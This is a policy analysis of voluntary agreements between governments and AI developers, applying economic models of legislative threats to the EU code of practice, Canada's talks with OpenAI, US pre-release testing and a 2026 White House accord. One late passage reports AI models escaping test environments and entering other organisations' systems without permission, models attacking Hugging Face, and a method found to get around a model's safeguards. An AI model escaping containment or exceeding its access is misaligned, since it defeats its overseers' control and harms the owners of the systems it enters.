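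*Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) assumes that a law will certainly follow if the talks fail, but that the company can offer legislators campaign contributions in return for a weaker one. Legislators weigh the contributions against public welfare, while the regulator who negotiates the deal cares only about welfare.

Suppose legislators put two-thirds of the weight on welfare and one-third on contributions. In the running example, the company's contribution lowers the legal requirement from R = 6 to R = 4. The company then spends 8 on compliance and 4 on the contribution, a total of 12. It would rather sign an agreement at any level up to about R = 4.9 because it would then avoid the contribution, even though 4.9 is stricter than the law.

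This result holds only if the company keeps its word. Glachant points out that almost no environmental agreements were legally binding, so a government's only way to punish a company that broke one was to pass the law later. A company that discounts the future will therefore keep a deal only if it costs less than the discounted cost of the law. If the company values next period's costs at 75% of today's, it will keep any deal up to about R = 4.2, which is still a little better than the law. If it values them at 50%, it will break any deal above about R = 3.5, and the government would do better to legislate.

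A company facing the threat of legislation will sign a voluntary agreement whatever its terms, because the worst that can follow is the same law at a later date, which costs the company less than the law now. Glachant calls this a "delaying" strategy. A government therefore learns very little from a signature about whether the company intends to comply. If the government doesn't know how heavily the company discounts future costs, it has to choose between a modest target that the company will surely meet and an ambitious one that it may abandon.

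Lobbying weakens the threatened law, which makes a deal look better by comparison. But that law is also the punishment for breaking the deal, so lobbying weakens the punishment too. In the simplest case that Glachant works through, deals have the largest advantage when legislators are moderately open to lobbying.

The delaying strategy looks like a serious concern for AI, because a frontier developer that expects the next year or two to decide its market position has good reason to value delay highly. This is an inference from the model, however, and nobody has measured how developers discount the cost of future regulation.

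### Companies that move first

A company can also weaken the threat by behaving better before anyone asks it to. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) assumes that a regulator has to work to get a law passed, for instance by gathering evidence and showing that the rule won't ruin the industry. More work raises p, the probability that the law passes. If the company has already made some improvements, a law would add less, so the regulator works less to pass one.

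Suppose that reaching a probability of p costs the government 18p² in the running example. The government pushes until p = 0.5 if the company has done nothing, but only to about p = 0.22 if the company has already moved to R = 2. That early move lowers the maximum the company will accept in a deal from 4.2 to 3.3. It also raises the minimum the government will accept, so it helps the company most against a government that bargains hard.

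Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that early self-regulation leaves society worse off if a deal follows and better off if the regulator can only legislate. This result depends on the regulator being able to influence p. In a variant where p is fixed and the regulator can influence only the strictness of the law, early self-regulation doesn't affect welfare.

Several frontier developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. The model gives a self-interested reason they might have done so, but does not show that this was their actual reason. Companies also improve their conduct to please customers, staff and investors, as the paper notes.

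### Threats against a whole industry

A legislative threat usually applies to every company in an industry, including those that refuse to help avert it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate the problem this creates with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. The government wants to cut total emissions to 16 and will tax both firms if they don't reach that target voluntarily. If only one firm takes part, it has to make the whole cut. The table gives firm A's profit first, then firm B's.

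| | Firm B takes part | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes part** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **Firm A stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

B earns more by staying out if A takes part (100 against 96), but more by taking part if A stays out (84 against 64), because acting alone is still cheaper than the tax. So one firm makes all the cuts and the other free rides. The industry meets the target, but at a total cost of 16 instead of the 8 it would have cost to share the cuts equally.

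With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm acting alone would earn 36, the same as under the tax. The voluntary approach could then fail because neither firm acts. Segerson and Miceli likewise find that free riding can make an agreement less likely.

Dawson and Segerson extend the result to any number of identical firms, and find that a subgroup generally takes part and meets the target. They assume that the tax is certain to follow a failure, and that only the total matters. The second assumption suits carbon dioxide much better than frontier AI, because one developer testing its models twice as thoroughly does nothing to make up for a rival releasing a dangerous one.

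Free riding is less of a problem if the government insists that every company sign, but that gives power to the most reluctant company. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), later published with Marco Mariotti, Manzini finds a "toughest firm principle", under which the company most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. Glachant notes that the model assumes a deal will emerge, because the regulator dislikes legislating, and covers only how the two sides divide the gains.

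Something similar happens in the running example if companies disagree about the threat. Suppose most of them put p at 0.5 and would accept R = 4.2, but one puts p at 0.1. A common standard that needs every signature can't go above R = 1.9. Governments can avoid this limit by letting companies sign separately, but this leaves some of them out.

### Pledges in a race

Environmental models leave out the pressure to finish first. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which require money and time, or skips them to move faster and risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

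If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

- Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any outside pressure.
- Between about 33% and 78%, both would be better off if both were careful, but each skips precautions.
- Below about 33%, both do better by skipping them.

Punishing everyone who skips precautions can help in the middle range, but it also discourages risk-taking in the lowest range, where it is beneficial in the model. So Han and colleagues let each developer offer a safety pledge before the race, which takes effect only if both agree. If a developer pledges and then skips precautions, either its rival slows it down and loses some speed itself, or an outside institution slows it down. Developers that never pledged face no punishment.

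In simulations where players copy whichever strategies do well, this system reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle range and does not curb risk-taking in the lowest. A successful type of player in the peer version pledges, keeps its word with others who pledge, and punishes cheats. It skips precautions against anyone who refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no head start. But when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some players pledge and cheat anyway.

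This supports pledges with penalties, which are closer to enforceable undertakings than to the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it, which is how a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as a risk worth taking. If the model included harm to the public, skipping precautions would be best for society in a much smaller range of cases.

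### The EU code of practice

With the European Union's code, the law has already passed, so the probability of legislation (p in the basic model) is 1. A developer that refuses to sign still has to comply with the AI Act, so any advantage from signing must come from lower compliance costs or easier treatment by the regulator.

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models that pose systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm. The final version has 12. Ten of these are in the safety and security chapter, which applies to between 5 and 15 companies worldwide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Lobbying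 could explain the drop, but the drafters may have merged some commitments, and the number of commitments is a poor measure of strictness. The March draft had already left out numerical performance indicators and said companies should not expect any in the final code.

Some European developers, including France's Mistral, also asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act itself, but the Commission declined, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports. A delay would have reduced the pressure on companies to sign the code. Mistral signed it despite having asked for the delay.

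The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code explains what a company gains by signing. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and it promised some leeway to those that needed time to carry it out. It expects companies that don't sign to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for example by comparing them with the code's. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can also discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, according to the Commission's page on the taskforce. A company can withdraw its signature at any time.

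The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. By 1 August, the day before the legal duties began, 26 companies had signed, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list later showed 21 full signatories.

Meta's Joel Kaplan said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). The Commission had offered legal certainty as a main reason to sign, so Meta was disputing that signing would provide it. Meta may have thought its own way of complying would be cheaper, or it may have expected weak enforcement, but its public statement doesn't show which.

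xAI's partial signature is harder to explain by a general dislike of regulation. The safety and security chapter, which it accepted, has ten commitments, while the two chapters it declined have one each. Companies seem to have compared costs and benefits chapter by chapter.

The code fits the theory of free riding well. Each developer has its own legal duty, so Google's signature doesn't relieve Meta of its duty. Meta, the toughest firm, also had little power over the final result because the Commission did not need its signature, though Meta and others may still have influenced the drafts.

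It is much less certain that the law caused companies to promise more than they otherwise would have. The timing of the signatures is weak evidence, because the Commission had asked existing developers to sign before 1 August. Some may have signed because they already did what the code described. A better test would compare each signatory's practices before and after signing, and compare them with Meta's.

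The strength of the threat now depends on enforcement. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Mondaq reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. The other set concerned safety and security. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The requests are consistent with the warning that companies that cooperate less will face more questions, though the office chose the first group because their summaries were missing, not because they had refused the code.

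The office has limited staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

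Draft EU rules from October 2026 would give the AI Office more time to fine developers. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. This would make it harder for developers to outlast the office's small team.

### Canada and OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

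Canada had no comparable law when its ministers confronted OpenAI in February 2026. On 10 February, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them children, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violating its policy on violence, but had not told the police.

Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, as reported by Osman (2026), in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Solomon and three other ministers met the company on 24 February. Two days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), sent Solomon a letter with the company's commitments. OpenAI would:

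- work with the Canadian government and experts to keep improving its criteria for reporting users to the police;
- set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police;
- direct users in distress to local services;
- get better at detecting banned users who return, as Van Rootselaar had done with a second account.

Minister Solomon said the letter lacked a detailed plan and that "all options remain on the table", according to Castanet's *Solomon to meet OpenAI CEO Altman in wake of mass killings*. The threat was vague, with no bill or deadline attached. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, was more specific. He wanted a national threshold at which AI companies must report planned violence, and consequences for companies that don't.

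OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Solomon on 4 March. Solomon said Altman agreed to provide a report on the company's new systems for identifying dangerous users and to review previously flagged cases under the new standards. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) adds that Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model. But BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* points out that many of the promises closely matched the February letter, and that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm the review of old cases.

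These concessions are roughly what the model predicts for a low or uncertain p. OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting users months before the letter, so it didn't have to change anything for O'Leary to write that the company would now report the account it had banned in June. The clearest effect of the talks was the police contact, which ministers requested, according to the letter, and which required little of OpenAI. The review of old cases would have been a larger concession, if OpenAI agreed to it.

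The threat of legislation may not have been the main pressure on OpenAI, however. The company also faced public outrage, a police investigation and a coroner's inquest, which would have given it reason to offer something even if no minister had mentioned new rules.

At the end of April, the safety institute was still negotiating what OpenAI would hand over, although Solomon had said earlier that month that the institute already had access to all the company's protocols. Solomon said the government must see the information before it could regulate, and warned that "hard cases make bad laws", according to Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*. Ministers had not yet decided whether a planned online safety bill would cover chatbots. For a few weeks, the talks gave the government a reason to put off regulating, as in Glachant's account of delay. There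 is no evidence that OpenAI intended this.

The delay was short, and on 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, which does cover chatbots. Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026) says that chatbot services would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and be open about when they report users in a crisis. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* links the bill to the outrage over the shooting.

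This outcome departs from the standard models, in which a deal prevents legislation. Solomon never publicly promised to hold back legislation in return for OpenAI's commitments, so the company had no assurance against it. OpenAI may still have influenced what the bill contains. In its letter, OpenAI promised transparency about reporting to the police, and according to the government's summary, the bill calls for openness about reporting thresholds, not the compulsory national threshold that Eby wanted. The similarity suggests some influence, but officials could easily have arrived at the same wording without OpenAI.

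British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill and said that self-regulation by platforms "is not keeping people safe" (Karadeglija and Lee, *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*, 2026). Her province had wanted more, according to The Canadian Press (*B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told Global News that the bill's value would depend on the details of the regulations (*Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*).

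CNA reports that officials expected the bill to take perhaps a year to pass and the new regulator another 18 months to set up. A company that gives little weight to the future would not find a law that far off very threatening. Until the law takes effect, OpenAI's commitments to Solomon carry no penalty of their own for breaking them.

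## Testing models before release: what each side gains and gives up

Canada's safety institute had to negotiate with OpenAI for information because no law entitled the institute to it. American and British officials likewise have no legal right to access models before release, so an official who wants to know whether next month's model could break into a power company's computers has to ask the developer for access.

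Developers have their own reasons to agree to testing. Government evaluators have classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that a company's staff mostly lack. Fixing a flaw before release usually costs less than withdrawing a product because of it. Cooperation may also earn goodwill from officials who buy AI systems and could cause other problems for the developer.

In exchange, the developer lets outsiders handle its most valuable secret and may have to delay a launch. The government contributes staff time and usually has to keep much of what it learns confidential. Testing may also make it harder for the government to shift blame to the company after an accident, because officials who had examined the model could hardly say they knew nothing about it. Nobody seems to have tested whether voters would hold the government responsible for that reason.

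### How a test works

CAISI's agreements cover testing both before and after release. Evaluators want to test models with reduced safeguards because they learn little about whether a model can write attack code if it refuses to. Someone who stole the model, or tricked it into ignoring its safeguards, could use any such ability.

CAISI tests AI models for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements allow work in classified settings. NIST explains that evaluators from other agencies can take part, and that they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts.

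In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, an anonymous former federal official said that earlier evaluations involved "a lot of hand holding" by developers, who explained what they expected a model to do. The official said agencies now felt ready to examine models themselves. If that is right, access has become more valuable to the government because it no longer has to rely on developers to interpret the results.

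Haven (2024) points out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that a company that hands over a model without further discussion barely disrupts its own schedule, but the evaluation is less thorough. Continuous discussion during the test produces a better evaluation but takes more of both sides' time.

The developer decides what happens after the test. Haven noted that the announcement of the 2024 agreements did not define which findings would call for action, and the full text was not public.

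A test can still be useful to a government that has no veto. If officials learn in advance that a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, they can repair their own systems before criminals get hold of it. Semafor's *View* argues that this head start is the real purpose of American testing, because nobody can yet certify a model as safe. The head start could also help the government's own hackers, which is one reason officials might want to keep results secret.

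### From Britain to five American agreements

Britain obtained the first promises in 2023, when leading developers pledged to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models. Haven writes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, but that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given the institute anything before launch. That April, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". The British institute shared test results with its American counterpart that summer, so a developer that deals with one government may also be giving information to the other.

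The Trump administration kept the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed under President Biden, although it was hostile to the thinking behind them. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, he presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware reports that the institute's main work stayed largely the same.

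When CAISI announced its three newer agreements on 5 May 2026, it said it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the new administration's priorities. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. This is good evidence that developers hand over models without a law requiring it. But the figure doesn't show how thorough the tests were, or whether any developer changed or delayed a model as a result.

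CAISI is also a rather fragile partner. Congress has never given it permanent legal standing. According to Tom's Hardware, its previous director, Collin Burns, lasted four days, and The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his past at Anthropic. *White House postpones executive order on AI*, by CNN's Gold and Holmes, reported that the announcement of the new agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by 21 May. A company that expects to benefit from its goodwill with CAISI over several years is taking a risk.

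### Bargaining over the 2026 executive order

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of the programme, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

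By 4 May, news outlets were reporting that the White House might make review before release compulsory. Tom's Hardware says that an early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have done so, and that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, gave the clearest public sign when he compared the plan to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug can go on sale. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down the comparison inside the administration.

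The next version was voluntary. Under the draft in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before they released it to other trusted partners. The draft ruled out using this provision to create a compulsory licence. Two unnamed sources told Gold and Holmes that some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days.

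The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

Trump told reporters he made the decision because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and thought it "could've been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

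The accounts of what happened behind the scenes come from anonymous sources. According to Görgen's summary of The Washington Post's reporting, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks each spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* says the Post also reported that the three warned the system could slow AI development. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating and that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory. The Post's sources said the delay surprised White House officials because Sacks had earlier said he could accept the order. Politico also reported a more mundane explanation, that top chief executives couldn't attend and would have sent deputies.

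Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. The order is nearly identical to the leaked draft, and the only large change is that the access period fell from 90 days to 30. The draft already included the bar on compulsory licensing, so that provision isn't evidence of a concession to Sacks.

Several details limit what the order does:

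- Thirty days is a maximum and not a waiting period, and the government gets no authority to block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.
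- Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, but the order contains no criteria for choosing them.
- The bar on compulsory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models. Another section preserves whatever legal powers federal agencies already have.
- Nobody can go to court to enforce the order. A developer that wants a legal guarantee of confidentiality needs a separate contract.

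### What moved the White House

The alarm over Mythos is the best-supported reason for the order. The administration had spent more than a year dismissing AI safety rules, and its policy changed within weeks of the announcement. Most of the order concerns defence against hackers, which Mythos made urgent. Engadget mentions a voter backlash over jobs and electricity bills as another possible reason. That might explain why Trump wanted to be seen acting on AI, but not why he acted on cybersecurity.

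Mythos explains the testing agreements less well. Two of them dated from 2024, and most of the 40 evaluations probably took place before April. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced theirs a day after the reports of compulsory review. They must have started negotiating earlier, although the alarm may have sped up the talks.

The only reasons Trump gave in public for postponing the order were fear of losing to China and an unspecified dislike of parts of it. The fear was a consistent theme of his, not an excuse he invented that day. But he signed almost the same text 12 days later, when China was no less of a rival. The fear seems to have had more effect on how long the government could hold a model than on whether there would be an agreement.

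There is decent evidence that the phone calls delayed the order. Several news organisations heard about them from people inside the administration, the timing fits, and Trump's public reason for the delay resembles the argument sources attribute to Sacks. It is harder to show that the calls changed Trump's mind, because he had opposed "foolish rules" for AI since at least July 2025.

The evidence that the calls changed the terms is weaker. The period fell from the original 90 days to 30, about four-fifths of the way to the 14 that some companies wanted. But nobody outside the talks knows the longest period the companies would have accepted, or the shortest that security officials would have. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* attributes the 30 days to a compromise between factions within the administration, which could have happened without the calls.

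"Industry" is also too broad a term for whoever influenced Trump. On the day he signed, OpenAI called for compulsory CAISI testing before release, and Anthropic praised the order. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests OpenAI had both safety concerns and a commercial motive, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies. Musk's xAI had accepted CAISI testing 16 days before the cancelled ceremony, so if Musk did object, it was probably to something more specific than government testing.

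Personal access seems to have mattered more than the number of people asking. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wrote to Trump asking for compulsory testing, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. The order instead made testing voluntary, with a shorter access period than the draft had. Sacks had left his White House job in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers.

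### Does speed bring security?

People who want American developers to move fast often argue that doing so is safer. Sacks told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. If so, holding back an American model will only briefly keep attackers from getting such abilities, but it will leave hospitals and banks defending themselves with older tools. Sacks concluded that the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave the companies alone.

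Reviews can also create queues. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft order, quote the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, government evaluators would be reviewing about six models at a time if each review took 90 days, and about two if it took 30. A developer that takes part would also launch later than a rival that doesn't.

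The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the opposite case. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and argues that it depends on three assumptions:

- **The lead will last.** Abiri replies that AI abilities spread too quickly, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
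- **Rules slow companies down a lot.** He says that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty, and cites research on environmental regulation in which the effects on competitiveness were generally small.
- **Being ahead makes a country safer.** He answers that without safeguards, the same race also gives hostile groups better tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and could lead to systems that nobody can control.

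When one government drops its rules out of fear, its rival has a reason to do the same, and both become more vulnerable without either gaining a lasting lead.

Adding one term to Hansen's model shows how this fear affects a negotiation. Suppose officials believe, rightly or wrongly, that each unit of protection costs the country k units of security by slowing its developers. The government's weight on protection then falls from δg to δg − k. With δg = 8 and k = 4, a safety-minded government bargains exactly like the industry-friendly one in the earlier example, which settled for about R = 3.5 when the law would have required 6. If legislators share the belief, their weight falls from 6 to 2, and the law requires only R = 2.

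Abiri is persuasive about the danger of a spiral, but the evidence that one is under way is mostly American. China has kept its compulsory filing system for public AI services, although that system doesn't cover unreleased models. His figures on the performance gap also measure general ability, so the gap in hacking could be large even if the average gap is small.

Both sides rely on the claim that Chinese developers are close behind. Abiri concludes that a lead of a few months is not worth much, while Sacks concludes that the United States has no months to waste. Which of them is right about a review period depends largely on what happens during it. If power companies and software makers use early access to repair their systems, a 30-day delay could improve security even if China catches up in six months, but if the time is spent only waiting for an evaluator, the delay achieves nothing.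 It would help to know how many serious flaws trusted partners fix in those weeks and how long each review takes, but neither figure is public.

Fear of China can also lead to tighter control. Ten days after signing the order, the administration cited that fear to justify restricting Anthropic's models.

### The voluntary framework since June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 (for general use) and Mythos 5 (for approved organisations). To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but an official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US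 Order*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government and the British institute both helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood that someone had found a way around the safeguards. It said the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

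The concern came from an Amazon report, though Anthropic disputed the report's importance, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The order also affected the NSA, which was supposed to run the new classified tests, because it had been using the latest version of Mythos. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, complained that the controls restricted only organisations that desperately needed to test their own systems.

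The administration let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments, which included reporting malicious activity and working with the government on procedures for future models. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This makes the deal more like an enforceable undertaking than a testing agreement.

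The episode changed what developers could expect if they refused to cooperate. CAISI could not stop a release, but the government had found another way to take a model off the market, so companies had reason to doubt that refusing a voluntary review meant avoiding review altogether. The episode also made a successful test less valuable to developers, because the government shut down Anthropic's models even though the company had cooperated with testers.

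OpenAI restricted its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, to selected partners while the controls on Fable were still in force. Sobhan reports that the government had asked it to. OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default, and Sam Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Anthropic's experience may have influenced OpenAI, and Nextgov reports that confusion over the directive was affecting how other companies launched models. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to be cautious with a model that could help hackers.

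None of this fairly tests the voluntary framework, because agencies had until 1 August to design it. They finished on time and briefed companies on 4 August. The order had called for them to design it with developers, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the morning of the briefing.

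The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders know of it only through unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, which a developer keeps on its own or its partners' computers. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and nobody can withdraw afterwards. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Evaluators therefore see something close to what the public will get, but the developer has less time to fix any problems they find.

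Secrecy is easier to justify for the hacking tests than for the definition of a covered model, because publishing the tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to get particular results. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that hiding the whole process prevents outside experts from checking it and invites suspicion that politically favoured companies get easier treatment. Nolan (2026) reported that smaller labs were also unhappy, and that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that opponents had sued federal agencies over the framework by early September.

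The best evidence that companies use the framework is Altman's statement in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", though he had good reason to speak well of it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say whether a review took place. A developer could therefore skip a review, or ignore what evaluators found, without the public learning of it.

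## The White House accord of September 2026

While federal agencies were designing the voluntary testing framework in the summer of 2026, the Treasury was working on a plan for a regulator that would vet AI models for safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan after AI companies complained about the improvised way the government had slowed their releases, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The new body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage firms it polices and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets.

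Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published much the same idea a few days before the plan became public. In his version, independent technical experts would review models, the industry would pay, and government agencies would help write the tests. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it.

By July the Treasury plan had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who usually joins a policy debate only when it carries political risk for the president. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for several weeks, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

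David Sacks may have contributed to that. In August he called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for long queues. He argued that calling the new body "self-regulatory" was a fig leaf, because it would report to the government and approve models before release (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account that quotes him at length). Sacks had apparently helped to delay the June order, so he plausibly helped to stop this one, but that is a guess based on his views and his access to Trump.

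The order might not have created a strong regulator anyway. The SEC can police brokers through FINRA because Congress gave it authority over brokers. No federal agency has comparable authority over the release of AI models, so a developer could probably have refused to join until Congress passed a law.

### From refusal to agreement in two weeks

The pressure on the White House grew in September. OpenAI's models had already attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Late in the month, OpenAI said that its models had also unexpectedly interacted with government websites, including those of the SEC and the Census Bureau,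 but that they had read only public information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". His post drew 165 million views, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece that suggests there was an organised campaign. On 9 September OpenAI published an essay calling for mandatory national safety rules (Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*).

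In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down while safety work caught up. Alberto describes the proposal's three stages in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside their offices, then laboratories in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually there would be some coordination with China. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction.

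Trump said no, explaining that "whoever wins AI wins". That month he also called warnings about AI a "HOAX". PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported on 15 September that neither he nor Congress was rushing to act.

Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with six of the companies. It includes neither new rules nor a slower pace of development, the two things he had turned down, so signing it did not reverse his position.

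### What the six companies signed

The document is 308 words long. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here just means AI, because Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use the new term. Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use.

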